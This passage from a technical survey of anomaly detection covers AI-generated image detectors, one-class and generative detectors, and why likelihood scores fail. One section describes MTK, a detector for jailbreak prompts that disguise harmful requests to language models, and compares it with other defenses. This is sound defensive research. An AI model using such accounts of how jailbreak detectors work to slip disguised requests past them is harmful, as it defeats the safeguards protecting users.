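With ProGAN fakes, the detector's performance depends almost entirely on blending, while with Stable Diffusion fakes it comes mostly from the DINOv3 features. In the Stable Diffusion case, blending helps the detector catch a few more fakes but also makes it flag more real images, and accuracy drops by about two points. Dhakal and colleagues argue that the version without blending had learned marks common to diffusion models, which don't help it detect GAN images. Their results on GenImage, a benchmark of eight generators, support this. Blending raised accuracy from 94.4% to 95.5% on generators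 similar to the training one, and from 77.7% to 88.0% on generators with a different design.

Blending did not help with features from DINOv2, the older version of the same network. Dhakal and colleagues suspect that points between two DINOv2 representations don't correspond to sensible images. Pre-training data may also explain DINOv3's strength. Xu and colleagues cite work that attributes the success of the newest image networks to the many generated images in their pre-training data. If that is right, a fake that is new to the classifier on top can still be of a type that the network underneath was pre-trained on.

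### Training on real images alone

Dhakal and colleagues tried to draw a tight boundary around real images by training on those images alone. They fitted a one-class support vector machine, which encloses its training points, to the images' DINOv3 features. Even after tuning, it did substantially worse than SimLBR on both benchmarks they used.

They argue that modern fakes look so realistic that their representations often lie close to those of real photographs. Photographs vary in subject, lighting and composition, and a region broad enough to cover all this variety can also include a good fake. The blends provide information about which kinds of difference matter, which real images alone can't provide.

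Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared detectors. CLIDE, which models only real images, had an average AUROC of 0.633 over 24 test sets. AEROBLADE, which measures how well a generator's own components can reproduce an image, reached 0.708. The best of the 11 detectors trained on fakes reached 0.940.

By contrast, *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization* (2026) presents a method that builds a compact feature space from a single class, either real or generated images, and draws the decision boundary in that space. The method beat existing detectors by up to 7.21 points of accuracy. So the poor results Dhakal and colleagues got from real-only training may be due partly to their choice of one-class detector.

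A detector can get information about which differences matter from language instead of labelled fakes. Xu and colleagues' own detector, SaySee, does this with a network that places images and sentences in a shared space. Subtracting the representation of "a real image" from that of "an AI-generated image" gives a direction, and an image's position along it serves as an anomaly score. These two sentences alone gave an average AUROC of 0.957 with a recent network called PE-Core, but only 0.557 with CLIP, barely better than chance.

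The full version of SaySee uses many pairs of sentences and corrects for file format with real images. It reached 0.982, against 0.952 for a linear classifier that used the same underlying network and was trained on about 320,000 labelled images. Xu and colleagues think that PE-Core may do better than CLIP because its pre-training data included more generated images. SaySee therefore shows that a detector can work without a labelled set of fakes, but it is weak evidence that one can work without any exposure to fakes.

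### Generators from 2025 and 2026

Ojha and colleagues' remedy works poorly on newer generators. In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the released detector, with its frozen CLIP features, on images from seven recent generators. It classified about 99% of real images correctly but caught between 0% and 2.7% of the fakes. It caught none from Nano Banana 2 or GPT-Image 2, the two commercial generators in the test. The real class had again become a sink for almost every image, even though the features were not trained on ProGAN. A new threshold would not help much, because in Xu and colleagues' tests on the latest generators the same detector had an average AUROC of 0.435, which is worse than chance.

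Other detectors in Jiang and colleagues' test made the opposite error, labeling most real images as fake. LOTA caught about 90% of the fakes but correctly classified only about 8% of the real images. Effort caught 69% to 97% of the fakes and correctly classified about 39% of the real images. Part of this could be another file effect, because the real images averaged 512 pixels a side and the fakes nearly 780.

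In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave every image the same size and file format. Four detectors published in 2026 had scored between about 91% and 98% on older benchmarks, but their accuracy was between 57% and 83% on images from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. One of them flagged 80.6% of the real natural images as generated and still missed 61.1% of the natural images from GPT Image2.

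When a detector errs mostly in one direction, a better threshold can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) reports that recalibrating the Effort detector with about 100 images from the test set raised its average accuracy on GenImage from 91.4% to 96.6%. This method requires examples from the new generators, so it can't be used until those are available.

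Retraining on newer fakes helps more. When Jiang and colleagues retrained the detectors on fakes from one recent generator, Qwen-Image, accuracy on the seven generators rose from 49.8% to 79.0% for the frozen-CLIP detector and from 56.0% to 92.8% for another detector, LTD. One of the seven generators is a later version of Qwen-Image.

The gain did not carry over to photographs in which a generator had changed one object or region. None of the 14 retrained detectors had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real images and its accuracy on fake ones) above 64% on these. Most of such an image is a real photograph, so it contains features that mark an image as real, and for most of the image they are correct. Rajan and Lee report that their detectors, which ignore those features, are better than conventional ones at detecting partly repainted photographs.

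## One-class detectors: drawing a boundary around normal data

A one-class detector trains without known anomalies, so it avoids the comparison that led the binary classifier to pass low blood pressure as normal.

About 95% of normal readings are within 19.6 points of the mean of 120, so a one-class detector with a 5% false positive rate flags every reading below 100.4 or above 139.6. It catches 85% of the known anomalies and 85% of the unseen ones, since the two groups are equally far from 120.

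| Detector | Normal flagged | Known caught | Unseen caught | AUROC, known | AUROC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | 5% | 91% | about 2 in a million | 0.983 | 0.017 |
| One-class detector | 5% | 85% | 85% | 0.967 | 0.967 |

The one-class detector catches fewer of the known anomalies because half of its false positives are now low readings, where the known type almost never occurs.

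The method works only if most normal data fit into a small, bounded region. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* calls this the concentration assumption. Some normal data can fall outside the region, as the tails of a bell curve do, and the assumption doesn't restrict where anomalies fall.

In practice nobody knows the exact curve, and each case has many measurements. The classic one-class methods fit a single boundary directly, which takes less data than estimating the density of normal data everywhere and then applying a threshold, as likelihood models do.

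### Planes and balls

The one-class support vector machine and support vector data description (SVDD) both date from around 2000. Both represent an input $x$ by a list of new features $\phi(x)$, but they never compute the features themselves. They need only the dot product of any two lists, which a formula called a kernel computes from the original inputs. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$, which measures similarity. It equals 1 when $x$ and $y$ are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart.

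The one-class support vector machine looks for a flat surface that separates the $n$ training cases from the origin, the point where all features are zero:

$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\phi(x_i)\rangle\ge\rho-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0.$$

Here $w$ sets the direction of the surface and $\rho$ sets its offset. The first two terms push the surface as far from the origin as possible. Each $\xi_i$ measures how far a training case falls on the wrong side, and the sum penalizes these violations. The detector flags $x$ as an anomaly when $\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle<\rho$.

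The origin takes the place of the missing anomalies. An input far from all the training data has almost no similarity to any training point, so $\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle$ is close to zero and the detector flags it. The boundary is flat in the new features, but it closes around the data in the original measurements. A reading of 70 therefore can't fall far on the normal side, as it does with a linear classifier.

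SVDD, which Tax and Duin developed, looks for the smallest ball that holds most of the data, with centre $c$ and radius $R$:

$$\min_{R,c,\xi}\ R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2\le R^2+\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0.$$

SVDD flags whatever lies outside the ball. With a Gaussian kernel, the two methods give the same boundary. In both, $\nu$ is an upper limit on the share of training cases that fall outside the boundary. If SVDD uses the raw blood-pressure readings, the ball is an interval. With $\nu=0.05$ and plenty of normal readings, the interval has centre 120 and radius 19.6. This is the detector in the table.

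Tax and Duin (2001) point out that normal data support only one side of this boundary, which makes it hard to decide how tightly to draw it. The normal readings give no reason to prefer a cut-off of 139.6 over one of 145, so the choice depends on how many false alarms the hospital will accept.

### Distance to the nearest normal cases

A simpler detector stores the normal data and scores an input by its distance to the $k$-th closest stored case, $x_{(k)}$:

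$$s(x)=\lVert x-x_{(k)}\rVert.$$

Suppose a nearest-neighbour detector stores 1,000 normal readings and uses $k=1$. A new reading of 120 will typically be about a hundredth of a point from its nearest neighbour, while a reading of 70 will be about 18 points from its nearest neighbour. A larger $k$ gives some protection against contamination, because a single anomaly among the stored readings can no longer make everything around it look normal.

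The distance is also a rough measure of density, since points in low-density regions are farther from their neighbours. If the $k$-th neighbour of a point in $d$ dimensions is at distance $r$, the density there is about $k/(nV_dr^d)$, where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1.

A nearest-neighbour detector can follow normal data of any shape. Suppose a factory fills bottles with either 250 or 500 millilitres. A single interval covering both sizes would also accept a bottle with 375 millilitres, but the detector can flag it because it is 125 millilitres from the closest normal bottle.

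A single distance threshold works badly when some normal groups are much more spread out than others. A common remedy is the Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density around a case with the density around its neighbours (Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues, 2024, *Critical Review for One-class Classification*).

### Deep SVDD

Raw distances mean little for images, where a slight shift of the camera changes every pixel. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, therefore trained a neural network to produce the representation and shrink the ball at the same time. Their method, Deep SVDD, fixes a centre $c$ and then adjusts the network's weights $W$ to bring the representations $\phi(x_i;W)$ of normal data as close to $c$ as possible:

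$$\min_W\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\lVert W^\ell\rVert_F^2.$$

The second term discourages large weights in each layer $\ell$. The anomaly score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre, $s(x)=\lVert\phi(x;W^*)-c\rVert^2$, where $W^*$ are the trained weights. Another version of the method also learns a radius and lets some training cases fall outside it, as SVDD does.

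A network can bring the first term to zero by outputting $c$ for every input, but then every input, normal or anomalous, gets a score of zero. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and proved that several design choices allow it.

If training can move the centre $c$, it can also set all the network's weights to zero, which maps every input to the same point, and put $c$ there. Ruff and colleagues therefore fix $c$ before training, at the initial network's average output on some normal data, and make sure it differs from the point that zero weights would produce.

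Even with a fixed centre, the network can learn to map every input to $c$ if it has bias terms, constants that a unit adds whatever the input. A layer with zero weights outputs only its constants, and training can adjust these until the network outputs $c$. Units with a bounded output, such as sigmoids, can cause the same problem. A large enough weight can push such a unit close to its ceiling for every training case, and the next layer can use this nearly constant output as a bias. Ruff and colleagues leave out bias terms and use ReLU-type units, which have no ceiling.

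These restrictions can make the representation worse. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) instead proposes keeping the bias terms and giving the network an extra task that it can't do with a constant output, such as reproducing randomly assigned labels.

*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse first among the basic method's problems. It adds that the centre and radius are set by rules of thumb, so the resulting ball may not be the best one.

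Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on ten handwritten digits and ten kinds of object in small photographs. They treated each class in turn as normal, trained on it alone, and used the other nine as unseen anomalies. The AUROC ranged from 0.885 to 0.997 on the digits but only from 0.508 (birds) to 0.759 (ships) on the objects. On frogs, deer and trucks, an older method that places a small bump of density on every training image scored 0.03 to 0.07 higher. Ruff and colleagues suggest that images in these classes share an overall layout or colour, such as a truck with street below and sky above, and that their network's local features suit such images less well.

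Later methods score much higher on the same photographs, but Hayashi and colleagues found that the top nine all use either outside images as anomalies or a network already trained to classify objects. Those scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector can do with normal data alone.

### An assumption about anomalies

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) showed that a detector that flags whatever is rare among normal data implicitly assumes something about anomalies.

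The best binary classifier compares the likelihood ratio $h_1(x)/h_2(x)$ with the threshold $(1-s)/s$, where $s$ is the share of normal cases. If anomalies are spread evenly over all possible inputs, their density $h_2$ is the same everywhere, and in suitable units it equals 1. The rule for labelling $x$ as normal becomes

$$h_1(x)>\frac{1-s}{s},$$

which is a threshold on the density of normal data. A detector that flags low density is therefore a likelihood-ratio test against evenly spread anomalies. Lau and colleagues use this equivalence to treat training with and without known anomalies as versions of one problem.

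In the blood-pressure example, suppose that anomalous readings are equally likely anywhere from 0 to 300. At the one-class detector's cutoffs, 100.4 and 139.6, normal data is 1.75 times as dense as the anomalies, so the detector is the most accurate possible classifier if anomalies make up about 64% of cases. Few hospitals would have that many. But by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector with a 5% false positive rate catches more of these anomalies, however common they are. The one-class detector accepts only 39.2 of the 300 points as normal, so it catches 87% of the anomalies, while the binary classifier catches 55%.

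Steinwart and colleagues use this to compare detectors without any real anomalies. For each detector, they add together the share of held-out normal cases it flags and a weighted share of the space it passes as normal.

According to Steinwart and colleagues, nearest-neighbour density estimates also assume that anomalies are spread evenly. The *Unifying Review* adds that the one-class support vector machine makes this assumption too, and describes it as a default for when nothing is known about the anomalies. Accurate information about them can improve detection, which motivates methods such as Deep SAD, which adds labelled anomalies to Deep SVDD.

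Whether anomalies are evenly spread also depends on the scale of measurement. If the hospital recorded the logarithm of blood pressure, the smallest region holding 95% of normal readings would cover blood pressures from about 101.2 to 140.5. The detector would catch about 83% of the known anomalies and 87% of the unseen ones. The difference is small here, but a neural network can greatly stretch some parts of the input space and squeeze others. Anomalies spread evenly over its representation may be nothing like real anomalies.

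### Anomalies that pass as normal

The one-class detector misses 15% of each sick group because those patients have readings between 100.4 and 139.6. A tighter boundary would catch more of them, but it would also produce more false positives. Only a different measurement can reveal the illness of a patient whose reading is exactly 120.

A detector can miss an anomaly because its input leaves out the context. The *Unifying Review* gives the example of a daily mean temperature below freezing, which would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in Antarctica. If a detector's only input is temperature and its normal data come from both places, it will classify that temperature as normal in either one.

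The region can also include places where no normal data lie, as with the 375-millilitre bottle. Deep SVDD pulls representations towards the centre of a ball but doesn't make them fill it, and *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows a case where a large part of the ball is empty. The detector classifies any anomaly that falls there as normal.

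Deep SVDD can also lose the feature needed to detect an anomaly, though it loses different features than a binary classifier does. It tends to drop features that vary among normal cases, because that variation moves their representations away from the centre.

Suppose, for example, that normal patients average 37°C with a spread of 0.3, independently of their blood pressure, and that we train a network to output 1 for every normal patient using only a weighted sum of the two readings. Temperature varies by under 1% of its average and blood pressure by about 8%, so the best network relies almost entirely on temperature. A patient with a fever of 41°C is 13 standard deviations from the normal output. A patient with a blood pressure of 180 and a normal temperature is only 0.6 standard deviations from it, and at a 5% false positive rate the detector catches about 9% of such patients. The binary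 classifier, which gave temperature no weight, would have caught the patient with high blood pressure and missed the one with a fever.

A plain ball around the two raw readings also misses the fever, because four degrees is small compared with the ball's radius of about 20. The *Unifying Review* warns that features with wide ranges can mask anomalies this way. Rescaling the readings to equal spreads fixes this for two features but doesn't help much with many.

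Suppose each case has $d$ independent features, all with a spread of 1 in normal data. An anomaly shifts only one feature, by three spreads, as in the blood-pressure example. The detector scores each case by its squared distance from the centre. This score averages $d$ for normal cases, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, and the anomaly adds 9 on average. With 100 features the standard deviation is about 14, so the extra 9 is hard to detect.

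| Number of features | Anomalies caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 7% |

A binary classifier trained on enough anomalies of this type would use only the relevant feature and catch 91% of them, however many other features there were. This may partly explain why detectors that model only real photographs do poorly against realistic fakes, although real image features are far from independent.

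Distance also has to reflect the differences that matter. According to the *Unifying Review*, a dog can be closer in raw pixels to a cat with similar fur than two cats of different breeds are to each other. A detector of non-cats therefore needs a representation that captures what makes an animal a cat, which is hard to learn from unlabelled pictures of cats.

### Harmless cases that are rare

One-class detectors measure how unusual a case is, not whether it is harmful. The detector in the blood-pressure example gives a healthy person with a reading of 95 the same score as a sick patient with a reading of 145. With cats as the normal class, the *Unifying Review* calls a dog an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm an outlier, and a newly created breed a novelty. According to the review, essentially the same methods detect all three, so a detector meant to find non-cats may well flag a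 LaPerm.

Ruff and colleagues saw this when they tested Deep SVDD on photographs of stop signs, some of which they had altered to fool image classifiers. The images with the highest anomaly scores included altered signs, but also ordinary signs that were badly cropped or photographed from odd angles.

Setting a lower false positive rate makes the detector flag fewer rare harmless cases, but also miss more anomalies. Adding the harmless cases to the normal training data is better, if they can be collected. When normal data change over time, for example because a factory installs new cameras, the detector needs new training data, or it will flag ordinary cases.

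### A detector for harmful prompts

A recent detector for language models, MTK, faces most of these problems. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built it to detect "jailbreak" prompts, which disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. New kinds of jailbreak keep appearing, so they trained MTK without any jailbreak examples, as they describe in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*.

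MTK compares each new prompt with a reference set of 800 benign prompts and 800 openly harmful ones. A language model processes a prompt in successive layers, each representing it as a list of numbers. At every layer, MTK ranks the 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts often look harmful in some layers and benign in others. Benign prompts should stay close to other benign prompts across layers, so their ranks should stay low. The researchers fitted an isolation forest to the ranks of benign prompts only. This one-class detector splits the data at random values and gives high scores to cases it can isolate in a few splits.

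On Meta's Llama2-7B, MTK's mean AUROC over ten types of jailbreak was 0.940, with individual results from 0.922 to 0.961. Its means on three other models were between 0.923 and 0.953, and its lowest single result on those models was 0.835. MTK did better than seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. All four are small open models from 2023 and 2024, so these results may not carry over to current models.

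Only the isolation forest learns from benign prompts alone. The ranks also depend on the 800 harmful reference prompts, so MTK uses known anomalies, though none is a jailbreak. Those reference prompts may overlap with the test, because Zhang and colleagues built all the test jailbreaks from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests that also supplied part of the reference set. Overlap probably doesn't explain much of the result, though. When they used one source of harmful reference prompts at a time, AdvBench gave AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the benign prompts, and another collection gave 0.818 to 0.929.

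The ranks seem to matter more than the isolation forest, but the forest also helps. Replacing it with a one-class support vector machine lowered the mean AUROC over three types of jailbreak from 0.938 to 0.878.

Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary benign prompts. MTK flagged 2% of these harmful-looking prompts and caught 95% of one type of jailbreak. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model as a judge, caught 99% of the same jailbreaks but flagged 55% of the harmful-looking harmless prompts.

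MTK had an advantage here because a quarter of its benign reference prompts also looked harmful and came from the same benchmark as the test prompts. When Zhang and colleagues added such prompts to the other detectors' training data, false positives on them fell, but recall usually fell too. For SaP, which draws a flat-sided region around safe prompts, false positives fell from 3% to 1% and recall from 73% to 41%.

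## Generative detectors: scoring by likelihood or reconstruction error

Like one-class detectors, generative detectors can train on normal data alone. Their anomaly score is either how badly the model reconstructs an input or how improbable the input is under the model.

In principle, then, an unseen type of anomaly stands out as clearly as a familiar one. This works with a single blood-pressure reading, because a bell curve fitted to normal patients scores the two sick groups the same way. With more measurements per case, both likelihood and reconstruction error can fail.

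### Rebuilding the input

An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves. The encoder turns an input of $n$ numbers into a shorter list, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into $n$ numbers. Training on normal data brings the output $\hat x$ as close to the input as possible, and the anomaly score is the error that remains:

$$s(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n (x_j-\hat x_j)^2.$$

The code is too short to hold every detail, so the network has to rely on regularities in normal data. It should reconstruct inputs without those regularities less accurately.

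Suppose a nurse measures blood pressure in both arms, and a normal patient's two readings are nearly equal. An autoencoder with a one-number code can store the average and output it twice. It reconstructs readings of 130 and 110 as 120 and 120, for a mean squared error of 100. It reconstructs 180 in both arms, or 70 in both arms, with no error. The detector therefore flags a difference between the arms but misses dangerously high or low pressure that is equal in both.

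Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this weakness is general. Without nonlinear units, the best autoencoder with a code of $d$ numbers keeps the $d$ directions along which normal data vary most. Let the columns of $V_d$ be these directions, at right angles and each of length 1. The network then rebuilds an input $x$, measured from the average case, as $xV_dV_d^T$. Now take any point $a=cV_d^T$, where $c$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Because $V_d^TV_d$ is the identity matrix,

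$$aV_dV_d^T=cV_d^TV_dV_d^T=cV_d^T=a,$$

so the error is exactly zero. The numbers in $c$ can be as large as one likes, which means that such points exist at any distance from the normal data.

Bouman and Heskes found similar behaviour in small nonlinear networks, both far outside the data and in the gaps between normal groups. If the factory that fills bottles with 250 or 500 millilitres records volume and weight, the two sizes lie on one line, which an autoencoder with a one-number code can learn. A bottle with 375 millilitres and the matching weight also lies on that line, so the autoencoder can reconstruct it accurately and miss the anomaly.

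A shorter code doesn't solve the problem, since the two-arm example already uses the shortest possible code, and a longer one makes it worse because the network can then learn to copy any input. Some detectors also check whether the code itself is unusual, which would catch the patient with 180 in both arms. But Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distance and density among codes are not always reliable either. They add that autoencoders fairly easily learn to rebuild anomalies that contaminate the training data. More than a year later, *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still describes the conditions under which these detectors are reliable as insufficiently understood.

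Diffusion models can also reconstruct an image after the detector adds noise to it. A model trained on normal images should make an anomalous image look more normal, which leaves a large reconstruction error. The amount of noise has a similar role to the code length in an autoencoder. Too little noise leaves most of the anomaly for the model to restore, while too much prevents it from restoring even normal images accurately.

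### Computing a likelihood

Likelihood models differ in how they compute an input's density. An autoregressive model goes through an image one pixel at a time, predicts the probability of each pixel's value from the pixels before it, and multiplies these probabilities together. A variational autoencoder models how its latent codes are distributed, but it gives only a lower bound on the likelihood.

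A normalising flow gives the density exactly. It is a reversible function $f$ that turns normal data into random noise with a standard bell-curve density $p_z$. The density of an input then follows from

$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The second term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. For the blood-pressure readings, $f(x)=(x-120)/10$ is enough. It squeezes ten points into one unit, so the second term is $\log(1/10)$ for every patient.

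A probability density adds up to 1 over all possible inputs, so raising it on normal data lowers it somewhere else. Detection depends on whether the density decreases on the anomalies.

### House numbers and photographs

For images, anomalies often don't receive lower likelihoods than normal data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow model called Glow on one image dataset and computed the likelihood of images from another. Detecting images from a different dataset is called out-of-distribution detection. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image.

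| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images from the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |

The model trained on animals and vehicles gave house numbers a much higher likelihood than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The average gap was about 3,300 bits per image, or about 1.1 bits for each of the 3,072 numbers that make up an image. The same thing happened with a flow trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers, and with a variational autoencoder and an autoregressive model. But a flow trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles a higher likelihood than house numbers.

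Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. House numbers already had higher likelihoods early in training, so stopping sooner would not have helped. Averaging five separately trained flows gave nearly the same result, as did using a flow whose stretching term was the same for every image, although that term had accounted for most of the gap in the original model. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all.

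### Anomalies that vary less than normal data

The images of house numbers have about the same mean pixel value as those of animals and vehicles, but a smaller variance. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the house-number collection "sits inside of" the other. They could raise an image's likelihood just by making it greyer, which moves its pixel values towards the middle.

The same thing can happen with blood pressure, even when the density is known exactly. Suppose a faulty monitor shows readings with a mean of 120 and a spread of 1, whatever the patient's pressure. These readings fall where normal data are densest, so a detector that flags low density usually ranks them as more normal than real patients' readings, with an AUROC of 0.06.

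Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average likelihood into parts to explain this. For normal data $P$, anomalies $Q$ and a model $P_\theta$, the average log-likelihood of normal data minus that of the anomalies is

$$D(Q\Vert P_\theta)-D(P\Vert P_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P).$$

Here $D$ measures how badly the model fits a group, and $H$ is the group's entropy, a measure of its variety. A detector needs the total to be positive. If the anomalies are much less varied than the normal data, the entropy terms can make the total negative even when the model is perfect. For the monitor, the first term is 1.81, the second is 0 and the entropies contribute −2.30, for a total of about −0.5.

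Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what an image shows. This fits with flows giving plain images high likelihood, since pixels in smooth areas are easy to predict from their neighbours.

### The choice of scale

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem goes deeper than poor models. An input is one description of a case among many. If two descriptions contain the same information, they say, a detector with unlimited data should flag the same cases under both. Detectors based on density don't, because a reversible function $f$ of a single measurement changes its density from $p(x)$ to

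$$\frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Suppose the hospital records each reading as the share of normal patients with a lower one. A reading of 120 becomes 0.5 and a reading of 90 becomes 0.0013. The conversion is reversible, but normal patients are now spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the density is 1 everywhere and can't rank anyone as unusual.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable scale can give the points almost any densities. Here, one could stretch the part of the new scale that contains the middle 5% of patients, those with readings between about 119.4 and 120.6, to ten times its length.

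| Reading | Density on the usual scale | Density as a share of patients | Density after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.00000015 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.00044 | 1 | 1 |
| 120 | 0.040 | 1 | 0.1 |

On the stretched scale, a detector set to flag the 5% of normal patients with the lowest density flags only readings almost exactly at 120 and passes a reading of 70. The model of normal data is perfect in all three cases.

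The stretched scale is contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely distort inputs on purpose. But a camera's settings and the way a researcher shrinks images are also choices of scale, and nobody made them so that anomalies would have low density. One of their example images has many near-black pixels and a few white ones, and most people would call the white ones anomalies. The white pixels occupy such a narrow range of colours that their density equals that of the black ones, so a density score flags only one shade of dark grey.

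### Errors in the model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failure to errors in the models instead. They argue that nobody would expect a house number to appear among photographs of animals and vehicles, even in infinitely many draws. The true density of normal data at house numbers is zero, and no change of scale can raise zero above a positive number, so a model that gives house numbers a high density is wrong.

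This can be true even though the model never seems to generate house numbers, as Zhang and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally probable, and 10,000 possible anomalies. A model moves 1% of the probability from the normal images to the anomalies and spreads it evenly. Each normal image now has a probability of 0.99 in a million and each anomaly has 1 in a million, so every anomaly is more likely than every normal image. Yet 99% of the images the model generates are normal, and its average log-likelihood on normal images has dropped by only 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83. With only 100 possible anomalies, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make every anomaly more likely than every normal image.

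Larger errors arise when a model has the wrong shape. Suppose someone fits a single bell curve to the output of the bottling factory, which is split evenly between two sizes. The curve peaks at 375 millilitres, a volume the factory never produces. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a similar example and suggests that models of images are often wrong in this way.

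Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes their density positive everywhere, so the two collections need not be completely separate, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption of zero density. But with noise this faint, the true density at a house number would still be extremely small on the ordinary pixel scale, so Le Lan and Dinh's reply does little to explain this failure. The entropy argument doesn't explain it either if house numbers have zero density, because $D(Q\Vert P_\theta)$ is then infinite for a perfect model, and no difference in entropy can outweigh it.

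Two findings support Zhang and colleagues on the image tests. First, they trained an autoregressive model to give a low likelihood to images from the other collection, and its likelihood on normal images stayed high. Models without the fault therefore exist, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. Second, the result varies with the type of flow. Glow gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, but a flow called ResFlow had an AUROC of 0.88 on the same pair in later tests. The image preparation may also have differed. Le Lan and Dinh's argument matters most where an anomaly is possible under the normal distribution but rare, as with most patients' readings.

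According to both papers, a detector needs some assumption about what the anomalies are like. Zhang and colleagues proved that any score computed from a single input detects some anomalies no better than chance, even if the model of normal data is perfect.

### Likelihood ratios and typicality

One way to state such an assumption is to divide the likelihood by that of a background model:

$$s(x)=\log p_{\text{background}}(x)-\log p(x).$$

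Researchers have used several backgrounds, including a second model trained on altered copies of the normal images, a model trained on a broad collection of images, and an ordinary file compressor. If both the model and the background assign plain images a high likelihood, the ratio cancels that advantage. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the ratio doesn't depend on the scale, because a change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor. But choosing a background means guessing how anomalies are distributed, and the ratio is the best possible score only if the guess is right.

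A typicality test measures how far an input's log-likelihood is from the average for the training data, so it flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) motivates the test with the geometry of high-dimensional data. Suppose the hospital takes 100 independent readings from each patient and rescales them to a spread of 1. As in the earlier example with 100 features, a normal patient's squared distance from the centre averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14. A monitor stuck at exactly 120, the average reading, gives a distance of 0, which is about seven standard deviations below the average distance. A typicality test flags this input, but a low-density threshold never can, because the centre is the point of highest density.

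Zhang and colleagues object that this choice of region is arbitrary. In 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable single sequence is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with close to 75 heads. Replacing any one of those sequences with all heads gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. They suggest that typicality tests help with images mainly because the tests correct for a known error, in which the model gives anomalies higher likelihoods than it gives training images.

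*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared these scores using ResFlow. The complexity score corrects for how simple an image is. The score in the last column uses a network pretrained on other photographs, rather than a flow, to measure how similar an image is to its closest match among the normal images. All the figures are AUROCs.

| Normal images | Anomalies | Likelihood | Complexity | Typicality | Likelihood ratio | Similarity alone |
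|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.995 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.949 | 0.446 | 1.000 |
| Animals and vehicles | Faces | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.702 | 0.989 |
| Faces | Animals and vehicles | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.183 | 1.000 |
| Clothing | Digits | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.945 |
| Digits | Clothing | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.969 | 0.087 | 1.000 |

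Every repair helps on the first pair but does worse than plain likelihood on at least one other. Someone who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like can't tell which repair to use.

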